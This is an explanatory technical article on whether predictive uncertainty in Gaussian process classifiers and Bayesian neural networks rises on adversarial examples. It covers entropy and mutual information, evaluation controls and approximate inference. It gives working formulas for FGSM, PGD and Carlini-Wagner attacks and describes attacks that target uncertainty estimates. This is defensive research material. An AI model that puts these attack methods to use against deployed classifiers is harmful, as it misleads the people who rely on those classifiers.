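# Predictive uncertainty on adversarial examples in Gaussian process classifiers, Bayesian neural networks and Gaussian process output layers

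## What are predictive uncertainty and adversarial examples, and how is one measured on the other?

Predictive uncertainty is a number that a classifier produces alongside its label to indicate how far the label can be trusted. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly to make a classifier give the wrong label. Around 2017, several research groups studied predictive uncertainty on adversarial examples. If it is higher than on clean inputs, a system can block attacks by refusing to answer when uncertainty is too high. In *Dropout Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks with Alpha-divergences* (2017), Li and Gal reported that uncertainty was higher on altered images of handwritten digits. In *Attacking Bayes* (2024), Feng, Rudner and colleagues re-examined several of the earlier tests, found errors in the code, and concluded that Bayesian neural networks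 have no meaningful built-in protection against adversarial examples.

The dispute concerns three families of classifier. A Gaussian process (GP) classifier uses a probability distribution over functions, and a Bayesian neural network uses one over the network's weights. A GP hybrid applies a Gaussian process to features that a deep network has learned.

### What a single network leaves out

An ordinary neural classifier ends in a softmax, a function that turns the network's raw scores (the logits) into positive numbers that add up to one. An output of 0.97 for "cat" can be read as 97% certainty only on the assumption that the network's weights are right. Training stops at one setting of the weights, but many others would have fitted the same data about as well. Networks with these different settings mostly agree on inputs that resemble the training data and may disagree badly elsewhere.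 A softmax computed from a single network can reflect overlap between classes, as with a scrawl halfway between a 1 and a 7, but it doesn't show how much the other networks would disagree, so it leaves out uncertainty about the weights.

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) attacked a maxout network, which is built from piecewise linear units, on handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. The network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

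A model that represents its own uncertainty keeps a whole distribution of candidates. It starts from a prior over the weights $\omega$, and the training data $\mathcal{D}$ turn the prior into a posterior, which gives more probability to the weights that explain the data better. The prediction for a new input $x$ is an average over the posterior:

$$p(y \mid x, \mathcal{D}) = \int p(y \mid x, \omega)\, p(\omega \mid \mathcal{D})\, d\omega \approx \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p(y \mid x, \omega_t).$$

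In practice the integral is intractable for a neural network, so one draws $T$ sets of weights, runs the input through the network with each set, and averages the outputs. The spread of the $T$ outputs shows how much the prediction varies with the weights, which a single network's output cannot show.

### Splitting the entropy

The usual measure of total uncertainty is the entropy of the averaged probabilities, $H(p) = -\sum_y p(y)\log p(y)$. It is zero when one class has all the probability and, for two classes, peaks at $\log 2 = 0.693$ nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms). This predictive entropy splits exactly into two parts:

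$$H\big[\mathbb{E}_\omega\, p(y \mid x,\omega)\big] = \mathbb{E}_\omega\, H\big[p(y \mid x,\omega)\big] + I(y;\omega).$$

The first term on the right is the expected entropy, which is the average entropy of the sampled models' predictions. It measures aleatoric uncertainty, the part that, under the models, comes from noise or overlap in the data. The second term is the mutual information between the label and the weights, which is how much one would learn about the weights from the true label. It measures epistemic uncertainty, or uncertainty about which model is right.

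Two sampled models and two classes are enough to see the difference.

| Outputs of the two models | Average | Predictive entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |
| (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |

In the first row, each model's prediction is fairly confident, with an entropy of $-0.9\log 0.9 - 0.1\log 0.1 = 0.325$ nats, and the remaining 0.368 nats come from the conflict between the predictions. In the second row, every model gives the two classes equal probability. Predictive entropy is the same in both rows, so it cannot distinguish them. This limitation is the core of the argument for mutual information in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection* (Smith and Gal, 2018). An ambiguous digit that is not adversarial also has high entropy,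 so a detector based on entropy will flag it.

Neither term on the right of the formula can be negative, so mutual information can never exceed the predictive entropy, and an input with a near-certain averaged prediction must also have low mutual information. A deterministic network always has zero mutual information because its "posterior" is a single point. Some early studies used the variance of the sampled probabilities instead of mutual information. Smith and Gal showed that this variance, summed over the classes, is the leading term in a series expansion of the mutual information. In the first row of the table, the summed variance is 0.32, close to the mutual information of 0.368.

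### How an attacker makes an adversarial example

The term "adversarial example" goes back to *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), which described tiny, deliberately chosen changes to test images that altered a network's predictions. The usual illustration, which *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still uses, is a pair of panda photographs that look the same to a human eye, but the network labels one correctly and gives the other a different label. Definitions vary a little, and the most common one, according to Smith and Gal, also requires the wrong label to have a high score. Here a wrong label is enough, because a high score for one class already means low entropy, and requiring it would prejudge how uncertain classifiers are on adversarial examples.

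The perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ is the largest change the attacker may make to an input, measured in a stated norm. The $L_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any one pixel, the $L_2$ norm is ordinary Euclidean distance, and $L_0$ counts the pixels that differ. Feng and colleagues used $L_\infty$ budgets common in the field: 0.3 for MNIST, 0.1 for FashionMNIST (small grey pictures of clothing) and 8/255 for CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes), with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

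The fast gradient sign method, FGSM, is the simplest attack. Goodfellow and colleagues take the gradient of the training loss $L$ with respect to the input and move every pixel by $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction raises the loss:

$$\tilde{x} = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

They explain why such a crude step works using a linear unit with $n$ inputs whose weights all have size $m$. Changing each input by $\varepsilon$, with the sign matched to its weight, shifts the output by $\varepsilon m n$. If the signs are random, the changes mostly cancel and the typical shift is only $\varepsilon m\sqrt{n}$. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so the aligned change shifts the output 28 times as much as random noise of the same size per pixel.

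Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step. Each round moves the image a short distance along the sign of the gradient, projects the result back into the allowed region around the original image and recomputes the gradient. PGD often runs for 40 rounds and often starts from a random point. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around individual images and found that the final losses were close together. They conjectured from this that no other attack based on gradients alone would do much better. If a model averages over sampled weights, the gradient has to come from the loss of the averaged prediction, or the attack will be weaker than it looks.

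FGSM and PGD fix the budget and look for the most damage. The $L_2$ attack of Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, turns this round and looks for the smallest change that alters the label. For a target class $t$ it minimises

$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c\cdot\max\Big(\max_{i\neq t} Z_i(x+\delta) - Z_t(x+\delta),\; -\kappa\Big),$$

where the $Z_i$ are the logits. The second term falls to zero once class $t$ has drawn level with its strongest rival, and a search over $c$ balances the two terms. The result is an approximation to the true minimum. *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (2017) set the distances that a Carlini-Wagner attack reached on small networks, in the $L_1$ and $L_\infty$ norms, beside provably minimal ones, and found room for improvement.

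Carlini and Wagner set the constant $\kappa$ to zero, so their attack's objective does not reward moving an example past the decision boundary, where the top two classes are about equally probable. High entropy on such examples may therefore reflect where the attack stopped more than it reflects the classifier. Raising $\kappa$ produces examples that the classifier gets wrong with high confidence.

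### What the attacker knows and wants

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's architecture and all its parameters and, if the model is Bayesian, can sample from the posterior. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks this access but can, for example, use a transfer attack, which involves training a substitute model, attacking it, and using the resulting adversarial examples on the real target. Transfer attacks often work because different networks tend to make the same mistakes on the same adversarial examples, even when their training sets differ. White-box tests are stricter, because a defence that works only while its parameters are secret has not removed the adversarial examples.

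The evidence divides more clearly by the attacker's goal than by the attacker's knowledge. Misclassification-only attacks, which include FGSM, PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack in their standard forms, aim for a wrong label and ignore the uncertainty. Uncertainty-aware attacks target the reported uncertainty, usually by aiming for a wrong label with uncertainty low enough to stay below the rejection threshold. Good results against the first kind do not guarantee good results against the second, and most published tests use only the first. *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua, 2025) still described attacks on the uncertainty of Bayesian models as rare.

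An attack can target the uncertainty estimate without changing the predicted label. Ledda, Angioni and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification*, distinguish an overconfidence attack, which lowers the uncertainty whether or not the prediction is right, from an underconfidence attack, which raises it. An underconfidence attack could make a doctor needlessly review many correct diagnoses. *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (2021) had already presented an attack that damages the uncertainty estimates and leaves every predicted label unchanged. *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (2024) explains that such an attack undermines the rule for rejecting uncertain predictions, so the system rejects more correct answers and keeps more wrong ones, and a user who watches only the labels doesn't notice.

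### Comparing uncertainty on clean and attacked inputs

The most direct way to compare clean inputs with adversarial examples is to plot a histogram of the uncertainty for each. A higher average on adversarial examples is a weak finding by itself, because a rule that rejects uncertain inputs works well only if the two histograms overlap little.

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve measures the overlap by plotting, at each uncertainty threshold, the share of adversarial examples above the threshold against the share of clean inputs above it. The area under the curve (AUC) equals the probability that a randomly chosen adversarial example has higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen clean input. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and one well below 0.5 means that the classifier is more confident under attack. Smith and Gal reported an AUC of 0.07 for predictive entropy in one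 of their 2018 tests, though Feng and colleagues later found faults in the code behind those curves. *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty* (2024) scored PGD examples twice, once treating high uncertainty as the sign of an attack and once treating low uncertainty as the sign. In its detection tests, epistemic measures did worse than total and aleatoric ones, the opposite of what Smith and Gal's argument implies.

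Selective accuracy is closer to how a deployed system would behave. It is the accuracy on the inputs that remain after the most uncertain ones are rejected, averaged over all rejection rates. Feng and colleagues use rates from 0% to 99% in steps of one percentage point, on a test set that is half clean and half adversarial. If the classifier gets every clean input right and every adversarial one wrong, accuracy is 50% before any inputs are rejected.

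- A perfect detector rejects all the adversarial examples first. Accuracy climbs to 100% at a rejection rate of one half and stays there. If the climb is a straight line, it averages 75% over the first half and 100% over the second, which makes 87.5%.
- A random detector rejects both kinds equally, and accuracy stays at 50%.
- An inverted detector rejects all the clean inputs first. Accuracy drops to zero at the halfway point, for an average of 25% and then 0%, or 12.5% overall.

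Feng and colleagues give these reference values, but the upper one is slightly too high and the lower one slightly too low, because accuracy does not rise linearly as images are rejected. With 100 clean and 100 adversarial images, a perfect detector that has rejected 50 keeps 100 correct answers out of 150, which is 66.7% rather than the 75% a straight line would give. Its accuracy after rejecting a share $r$ of the images, up to half, is $0.5/(1-r)$. The exact average is $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\log 2$, or 84.7%, for the perfect detector and 15.3% for the inverted one. Feng and colleagues' own results fit the exact lower value. In a related test that replaced the adversarial half with attacked images from a different dataset, their three CIFAR-10 networks scored between 15.2% and 15.3%.

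Assuming that every attack succeeds is a more serious mistake. One of the Bayesian networks still classified 42% of the FGSM-altered digits correctly. Accuracy on the mixture of clean and altered digits is therefore near 71% before any inputs are rejected, and a detector that rejects at random would also score 71%. Against a weak attack, selective accuracy can thus be high because the classifier still labels many altered inputs correctly, even if its uncertainty contributes nothing.

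### Controls for a fair test

Even a clean separation between the histograms has several possible causes, and a fair test needs three controls to tell them apart.

The first control is random noise of the same size as the adversarial perturbation. If uncertainty rises just as much on noisy images, the detector responds to any disturbance and will reject blurred or grainy photographs along with the attacks. Smith and Gal rightly included noisy images among the inputs a detector should accept, but Feng and colleagues found that a cropping error had corrupted those images and made the ROC curves look better than they should have. Feng and colleagues also ran their own noise control using selective accuracy, and half-noisy sets scored almost as high as purely clean ones. This shows that the networks still label noisy images correctly, but the histograms are needed to check whether the noise changed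 the uncertainty.

The second is the entropy of a deterministic network, ideally one with the same weights. Smith and Gal obtained it by switching off their model's randomness at test time. Any single softmax has an entropy, and if that entropy separates attacked from clean inputs equally well, the distribution over models has added nothing.

Clean inputs that the classifier gets wrong are the control that studies most easily overlook. Ledda and colleagues point out that a good uncertainty measure should rise with the probability of a mistake. Successful adversarial examples are all mistakes, while clean test images are mostly classified correctly, so comparing the two mixes the effect of the attack with the effect of being wrong. Comparing adversarial examples with ordinary errors separates these effects. If the two sets have similar uncertainty, the measure detects errors in general, which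 is useful but different from detecting attacks. If the adversarial examples have lower uncertainty, the attack has made its mistakes harder to catch than ordinary errors.

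## How does a Gaussian process classifier work out its uncertainty?

A Gaussian process classifier has a posterior over latent functions instead of network weights. Each latent function $f$ assigns a real-valued score to every possible input. A positive score favours class 1 and a negative score favours class 0. The standard textbook, *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning* by Rasmussen and Williams (2006), builds the classifier from a prior over these functions, a squashing function that turns scores into probabilities, and an approximation to the posterior.

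### The prior and the kernel

A Gaussian process is a distribution over functions whose values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. For $N$ training inputs, the prior over the vector of scores is

$$\mathbf{f} \sim \mathcal{N}(\mathbf{0}, K), \qquad K_{ij} = k(x_i, x_j).$$

The zero mean favours neither class before the data come in. The kernel $k$, also called the covariance function, sets how strongly the scores of two inputs vary together. In *Covariance Functions* (2006), the textbook's chapter on kernels, Rasmussen and Williams start from the assumption that inputs close to each other probably have similar labels, and the kernel defines what "close" means. According to Duvenaud's *The Kernel Cookbook*, the choice of kernel determines almost everything about how a GP model generalises.

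The most familiar choice is the squared exponential or radial basis function (RBF) kernel:

$$k(x, x') = \sigma_f^2 \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|x - x'\|^2}{2\ell^2}\right).$$

Here $\sigma_f^2$ is the prior variance of the score, and the length-scale $\ell$ is the unit in which the model measures distance. Scores of inputs one length-scale apart have a correlation of 0.61, which falls to 0.14 at two length-scales and 0.01 at three. In practice one chooses $\sigma_f$ and $\ell$ by maximising the marginal likelihood, which is the probability of the training labels under the model.

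### Squashing the scores

A score can be any real number, so the classifier needs a function that maps it to a probability. *Bayesian Classification With Gaussian Processes* (Williams and Barber, 1998) used the logistic function. The other common choice is the probit function $\Phi$, the cumulative probability of a standard normal distribution. It turns a score of 0 into a probability of 0.5 and a score of 2 into 0.977.

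The probit is equivalent to adding zero-mean Gaussian noise of variance 1 to the score $f$, then assigning class 1 if the sum is positive and class 0 if it is negative. The probability of class 1 is then exactly $\Phi(f)$. This form makes the later formulas easy to derive, and *Scalable Variational Gaussian Process Classification* (Hensman, Matthews and Ghahramani, 2014) uses it in one of its derivations.

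With more than two classes, the usual model has one latent function per class and a softmax over their values.

### Why the posterior has no closed form

Write $s_n = +1$ for a training example of class 1 and $s_n = -1$ for one of class 0. Bayes' rule gives

$$p(\mathbf{f} \mid \mathbf{y}) = \frac{1}{p(\mathbf{y})}\, \mathcal{N}(\mathbf{f} \mid \mathbf{0}, K) \prod_{n=1}^{N} \Phi(s_n f_n).$$

In regression with Gaussian noise, every factor is Gaussian. A product of Gaussians is also Gaussian, so linear algebra gives the exact posterior. In classification, the probit factors are S-shaped, so the product is a skewed distribution without a standard form.

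The constant $p(\mathbf{y})$ is the obstacle to this calculation. In the noisy-score version, the labels give only the signs of the noisy scores, so $p(\mathbf{y})$ is the probability that $N$ correlated Gaussian variables all have the required signs. There is no general formula for that probability, and $N$ is 60,000 on MNIST.

The usual solution is to approximate the posterior over the training scores with a Gaussian $\mathcal{N}(\boldsymbol{\mu}, S)$. Most work chooses $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ and $S$ by one of three methods.

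- The Laplace approximation puts $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ at the peak of the posterior and takes $S$ from the curvature there, with $S^{-1} = K^{-1} + W$. The diagonal matrix $W$ holds the curvature of the negative log likelihood.
- Expectation propagation (EP) replaces each probit factor with a Gaussian factor. It removes one of these at a time, puts the true factor back in, computes the mean and variance of the result, and adjusts the Gaussian factor to match them. It cycles through the data until the factors stop changing.
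- Variational inference chooses the Gaussian with the smallest Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from itself to the posterior. Since the posterior is unknown, the method maximises a lower bound on $\log p(\mathbf{y})$, which comes to the same thing.

A model with one training example can be checked by hand. If the example belongs to class 1 and the prior variance is 9, the noisy scores behind its label and a second label at the same input each have variance 10, and their covariance is 9. Their correlation is therefore 0.9, and the exact probability that the second label is also class 1 is $\tfrac12 + \arcsin(0.9)/\pi = 0.856$.

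| Method | Mean of the score | Variance of the score | Probability of class 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | 2.27 | 3.84 | 0.856 |
| Laplace | 1.42 | 2.78 | 0.768 |
| EP | 2.27 | 3.84 | 0.849 |
| Variational | 2.25 | 3.16 | 0.865 |

The posterior has a long tail on the right, so its peak lies well below its mean, which makes Laplace underconfident. With a single example, EP matches the exact mean and variance by construction, and the small error in its probability comes from ignoring the skew. With more data, EP no longer matches them exactly, but in *Assessing Approximations for Gaussian Process Classification*, Kuss and Rasmussen (2005) found it more accurate than Laplace and surprisingly accurate compared with Markov chain Monte Carlo, which samples from the posterior. Some variational schemes do worse than the one in the table. In benchmark tests by Hensman and colleagues, a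 mean-field version, which treats the noisy scores as independent, often gave overconfident predictions.

The values in the variance column run from 2.78 to 3.84, even though every row uses the same model and data. Raw variances therefore aren't comparable between adversarial studies that used different approximations, and a rejection threshold tuned under one approximation won't carry over to another.

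### The prediction at a new input

Given $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ and $S$, the score at a test point $x_*$ is also Gaussian. Let $\mathbf{k}_*$ be the vector of kernel values between $x_*$ and the training inputs, and let $\mathbf{a} = K^{-1}\mathbf{k}_*$. The latent mean and variance are

$$m = \mathbf{a}^\top \boldsymbol{\mu}, \qquad v = k(x_*, x_*) - \mathbf{a}^\top (K - S)\,\mathbf{a}.$$

The mean is a weighted sum of the training scores. The variance is the prior variance at this point minus the reduction due to the training data. In regression with a fixed kernel, $v$ depends only on where the training inputs lie, not on their labels. In classification, the labels also affect $v$, but only through $S$.

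The last step averages $\Phi(f)$ over this Gaussian. Adding the unit noise to a score with mean $m$ and variance $v$ gives a Gaussian with mean $m$ and variance $1 + v$, and the probability that it is positive is

$$p(y_* = 1) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{1+v}}\right).$$

If the latent mean is 2, a latent variance of $v = 0.1$ gives a probability of $\Phi(1.91)$, or about 0.97, while $v = 8$ gives $\Phi(0.67)$, or about 0.75. The second prediction is less confident only because the score is more uncertain. Predictive entropy rises from 0.13 to 0.57 nats.

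This shrinking towards one half never changes the predicted label, since $m/\sqrt{1+v}$ has the same sign as $m$. Latent variance can therefore lower the classifier's confidence in a wrong label, but it can't correct the label.

### Far from the training data

With an RBF kernel, every entry of $\mathbf{k}_*$ approaches zero as the test point moves away from the training data. The latent mean then approaches the prior mean of zero, the latent variance approaches $\sigma_f^2$, and the predicted probability of class 1 approaches $\Phi(0) = 0.5$. In the one-example model under EP, this probability is 0.85 at the training input, 0.69 one length-scale away, 0.54 at two and 0.50 at three.

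This return to one half is the main reason to hope that a GP classifier will flag strange inputs, but it is a property of the kernel and the zero prior mean. Other Gaussian processes lack it. The simplest linear kernel, $k(x, x') = x \cdot x'$, is equivalent to Bayesian linear regression on the scores. Let the latent mean and variance at some input $x$ be $a > 0$ and $b$. Scaling the input to $tx$ multiplies the mean by $t$ and the variance by $t^2$, so the prediction is

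$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{ta}{\sqrt{1 + t^2 b}}\right).$$

This probability grows with $t$ and levels off at $\Phi(a/\sqrt{b})$. With $a = 1$ and $b = 0.1$, it is 0.83 at $x$ and 0.999 at $10x$. The classifier becomes more confident even though the latent variance grows from 0.1 to 10.

Some kernels lie between these two. Rasmussen and Williams give one that corresponds to a neural network with infinitely many hidden units. Functions drawn from this kernel's prior level off at large inputs instead of returning to zero. As inputs move away from the data, the classifier can therefore keep much of the confidence it had at the edge of the data.

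### Confidence and latent variance are different outputs

Studies of GP classifiers use "uncertainty" for two quantities. The first is confidence, the distance of the predicted probability from one half, which alone determines the predictive entropy when there are two classes. The second is the latent variance $v$, which for an RBF kernel acts as a measure of distance from the training data.

An attack can change either one without the other. The table starts from a clean input of class 1 and lists four ways an attacker could get the wrong label.

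| Input | $m$ | $v$ | Probability of class 1 | Change in the two outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 2 | 0.1 | 0.97 | |
| Attacked | −2 | 0.1 | 0.03 | Neither changes |
| Attacked | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.46 | Confidence falls |
| Attacked | −5.7 | 8 | 0.03 | Variance rises |
| Attacked | −0.1 | 8 | 0.49 | Confidence falls and variance rises |

The input with $m = -2$ would get past a detector based on either output, because it has moved from a region full of class 1 examples to one where the model predicts class 0 with equal confidence. A misclassification-only attack that stops just past the decision boundary produces an input like the one with $m = -0.1$ and $v = 0.1$, which a detector based only on latent variance would miss. With $m = -5.7$ and $v = 8$, the large score cancels the effect of the large variance, as it does with the linear kernel, so a detector based on entropy would not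 flag the input. A study that reports only one of the two outputs therefore doesn't show how the other changed.

### The cost of many training points

The method has to invert or factorise the $N \times N$ matrix $K$, which takes a number of operations proportional to $N^3$ when done exactly. For the 60,000 training images of MNIST, $K$ has 3.6 billion entries, and one factorisation takes on the order of $10^{14}$ operations. Fitting the kernel parameters requires a new factorisation at every step.

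Inducing points cut this cost. The idea is to summarise the function by its values $\mathbf{u}$ at $M$ chosen inputs, with $M$ much smaller than $N$, and to predict everything else from those values. The chosen inputs need not be training examples, and the fitting procedure can move them around. Hensman and colleagues put a Gaussian $q(\mathbf{u}) = \mathcal{N}(\boldsymbol{\mu}, S)$ on the values and fit it, together with the positions of the points and the kernel parameters, by maximising

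$$\log p(\mathbf{y}) \;\ge\; \sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbb{E}_{q(f_n)}\big[\log p(y_n \mid f_n)\big] \;-\; \mathrm{KL}\big[q(\mathbf{u}) \,\|\, p(\mathbf{u})\big].$$

The sum is larger for functions that explain the labels better. The KL term penalises the distribution over $\mathbf{u}$ for moving away from the prior, so the variance shrinks only where the data justify it. Each expectation is a one-dimensional integral that is easy to compute with a standard numerical rule. Because the sum runs over training examples, a small random batch gives an unbiased estimate of its gradient, and the optimiser never has to process the whole dataset at once. Computing the KL term takes about $M^3$ operations.

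Hensman and colleagues tested the method on MNIST by separating odd digits from even ones. With 200 inducing points and batches of ten images, the classifier labelled 97.8% of the test images correctly. They also trained it on records of 5.9 million flights to predict delays, and within minutes it outperformed a linear classifier, which had a 37% error rate. They had only been able to run an earlier sparse method, Generalized FITC, on a few thousand examples.

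The inducing points replace the training inputs in the formula for the latent variance $v$, which otherwise keeps its form. With an RBF kernel, $v$ then measures distance from the nearest inducing points rather than the training data, and it returns to the prior variance where there are no inducing points nearby, even among training data. On a two-dimensional test problem, Hensman and colleagues found that their method moved the inducing points towards the decision boundary. This placement helps classification but is less suited to detecting attacks, because an ordinary input deep inside its class could have a higher variance than an adversarial example near the boundary. The problem is smaller when the length-scale is long, because a few inducing points can then cover a wide region.

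### Why standard kernels struggle with images

An RBF kernel on raw pixels compares two images by Euclidean distance, which is a poor measure of whether they show the same thing. For example, an image might show a white vertical stroke, 20 pixels tall and one pixel wide, on a black background. Moving the stroke one pixel to the side turns 20 pixels off and 20 others on, for a squared distance of 40. Erasing it changes only 20 pixels, for a squared distance of 20. With a length-scale of 5 and a prior variance of 1, the kernel value is 0.45 between the stroke and its shifted copy and 0.67 between the stroke and a blank image. A GP classifier with this kernel would need training examples of the stroke in many positions to learn that they all belong to the same class.

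Rasmussen and Williams describe giving each pixel its own length-scale as a standard extension. This lets the model ignore pixels that never matter, such as those in the corners of MNIST images. It doesn't help with the stroke, because the stroke's position varies across pixels that do matter. The problem is worse with colour photographs, where the same object appears at different sizes, against different backgrounds and in different light. The 97.8% accuracy on odd and even digits is modest, as convolutional networks exceed 99% on the harder task of telling all ten digits apart.

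Rasmussen and Williams also describe a more flexible construction, which passes the input through an arbitrary nonlinear map and applies an ordinary kernel to the result. GP hybrids use this construction with a deep network as the map.

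## How does a Bayesian neural network work out its uncertainty?

A Bayesian neural network (BNN) has the same layers as an ordinary network, but it averages its predictions over a posterior on the weights. Nobody can compute this posterior exactly for a network large enough to be useful, so every BNN in the adversarial literature approximates it. The choice of approximation affects the uncertainty.

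### The prior and the posterior

The usual prior gives each weight an independent Gaussian distribution with mean zero. Li and Gal use a variance of 1 for the weights and note that the biases often get a single fixed value for simplicity. With a prior variance of $\sigma_0^2$, Bayes' rule gives

$$-\log p(\omega \mid \mathcal{D}) = -\sum_{n} \log p(y_n \mid x_n, \omega) + \frac{\|\omega\|^2}{2\sigma_0^2} + \text{constant}.$$

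The sum is the cross-entropy loss of ordinary training. *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues, 2015) points out that the next term is weight decay, the standard penalty on large weights. Ordinary training with weight decay therefore searches for the peak of the posterior. A BNN uses the same loss but also needs the rest of the posterior.

The constant contains $\log p(\mathcal{D})$, and $p(\mathcal{D})$ is an integral over every possible setting of the weights. A network's output is a nonlinear function of its weights, so the integral has no exact solution even for regression with Gaussian noise, which can be solved exactly with a Gaussian process.

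The posterior also has many peaks. Swapping two hidden units along with their incoming and outgoing weights leaves the network's function unchanged, so a layer of 50 units has 50!, or about $3 \times 10^{64}$, equivalent orderings. An approximation needs to cover only one of these copies, because they all make the same predictions. Other peaks correspond to different functions, which is a harder problem because these functions fit the training data about equally well but disagree elsewhere.

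### One prediction, step by step

A Bayesian neural network makes a prediction by drawing $S$ settings of its weights, running the input through the network once with each, and averaging the class probabilities. The predicted label is the class with the highest average. The mutual information, which measures how much the sampled networks disagree, is the entropy of the average minus the average of the $S$ separate entropies. Suppose four sampled networks classify a digit that is either a 3 or an 8, and give the 3 probabilities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.85 and 0.30. The average is 0.75, with an entropy of 0.562 nats. The four separate entropies average 0.389, so the mutual information is 0.173. If the last network had given 0.90 instead of 0.30, the mutual information would have been only 0.007, so nearly all of it comes from that one network. With few samples, the estimate tends to be too low because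 the sample may miss rare weight settings that give different predictions, and it can never exceed $\log S$.

### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) draws its samples by simulating a particle moving over a landscape. The particle's position is the current weights, and the landscape's height is the negative log posterior. Each iteration gives the particle a random momentum, follows its motion in many small steps using the gradient of the height, and proposes the end point as the new sample. Numerical error in the steps makes the total energy drift, so the sampler accepts the proposal with probability $\min(1, e^{-\Delta H})$, where $\Delta H$ is the change in energy. The unknown $p(\mathcal{D})$ cancels out of this difference. According to *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025), the long directed moves explore the posterior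 much better than a random walk.

HMC makes no assumption about the posterior's shape, and its samples are exact in the limit of an infinitely long run. But it takes a lot of computation, because every small step needs the gradient over the whole training set. In the largest study of this kind, *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) spread the work over 512 of Google's TPU processors. Their CIFAR-10 network needed 70,248 gradient steps per sample. They ran three chains of 290 samples each, including the 50 that they discarded from the start of each chain, which took about 61 million passes through the training set in total. Feng and colleagues put the practical limit of full HMC at a few hundred thousand weights.

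The samples show why simpler approximations have trouble. On a flat slice through the weight space, three samples from a single chain appeared to lie on separate peaks, within a region of high probability that was far from Gaussian. For some test images, networks sampled from one chain varied between giving the true label a probability near 1 and near 0. Each network was overconfident on these images and only their averaged prediction was uncertain, so most of the uncertainty was mutual information.

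Even Izmailov and colleagues couldn't prove that their chains had converged. They compared the variation between chains with the variation within them. The two nearly matched for about 91% of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10, but differed greatly for some individual weights. The chains had therefore settled in different parts of the weight space while making mostly similar predictions.

A more accurate approximation of the posterior did not guarantee better results on unfamiliar inputs. When model confidence was used to distinguish CIFAR-10 test images from photographs of house numbers, HMC reached an AUC of 0.88, compared with 0.85 for an ensemble of ordinary networks and 0.99 for a specialised detector. On CIFAR-10 images corrupted by blur, noise and other distortions, HMC classified 71% correctly and the ensemble 77%.

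### Mean-field variational inference

Variational inference, which GP classifiers also use, fits a simple distribution $q(\omega)$ to the posterior by optimisation. Blundell and colleagues called their version for network weights Bayes by Backprop. It gives every weight its own Gaussian, independent of the others (the "mean-field" assumption), and minimises

$$\mathcal{F} = \mathrm{KL}\big[q(\omega)\,\|\,p(\omega)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{q(\omega)}\big[\log p(\mathcal{D}\mid\omega)\big].$$

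This loss is the negative of the lower bound that sparse GP classifiers maximise, with weights in place of function values. At each training step, the algorithm draws standard Gaussian noise $\epsilon_j$ for each weight, sets $\omega_j = \mu_j + \sigma_j\epsilon_j$, computes the loss and passes the gradient back to the mean $\mu_j$ and standard deviation $\sigma_j$. Learning two values for each weight doubles the number of trainable parameters. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) adds that training and prediction become significantly slower.

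The independence assumption tends to make $q$ too narrow. If two weights each have a posterior variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, the best independent fit gives each a variance of $1 - 0.9^2 = 0.19$.

A larger loss comes from the direction of the KL divergence. Li and Gal explain that this direction penalises $q$ for putting probability where the posterior has none, but not for missing places where the posterior has some. The table illustrates this with a posterior over one weight that has two equal peaks of variance 1, at $-4$ and $4$. It compares two Gaussian fits under both directions of the divergence.

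| Gaussian fit | KL from fit to posterior | KL from posterior to fit |
|---|---|---|
| One peak only (mean 4, variance 1) | 0.69 | 15.3 |
| Both peaks (mean 0, variance 17) | 2.10 | 0.72 |

Variational inference minimises the quantity in the middle column, so it selects the one-peak fit, which leaves out half of the posterior. Suppose that networks at one peak give class A a probability of 0.95 for some input and networks at the other give it 0.05. The true posterior then has a predictive entropy of 0.693 nats, of which 0.495 is mutual information. With the one-peak fit, the entropy is 0.199 nats and the mutual information is zero. The wide fit is also poor, because it puts much of its probability between the peaks, where the networks fit the data badly.

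### Monte Carlo dropout and the alpha-divergence version

Dropout is a common training technique that switches off random units on each pass to prevent overfitting. It is usually turned off for testing, but Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on, makes several passes with different units missing, and treats each pass as a sample from the posterior.

*Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) provides the justification. It defines a variational distribution in which each weight matrix is a fixed matrix $M$ with some columns randomly set to zero. The variational objective then reduces, after some approximation, to the ordinary dropout loss with weight decay. Training a network with dropout therefore fits the approximate posterior, and the only extra computation is the additional passes, which can run in parallel.

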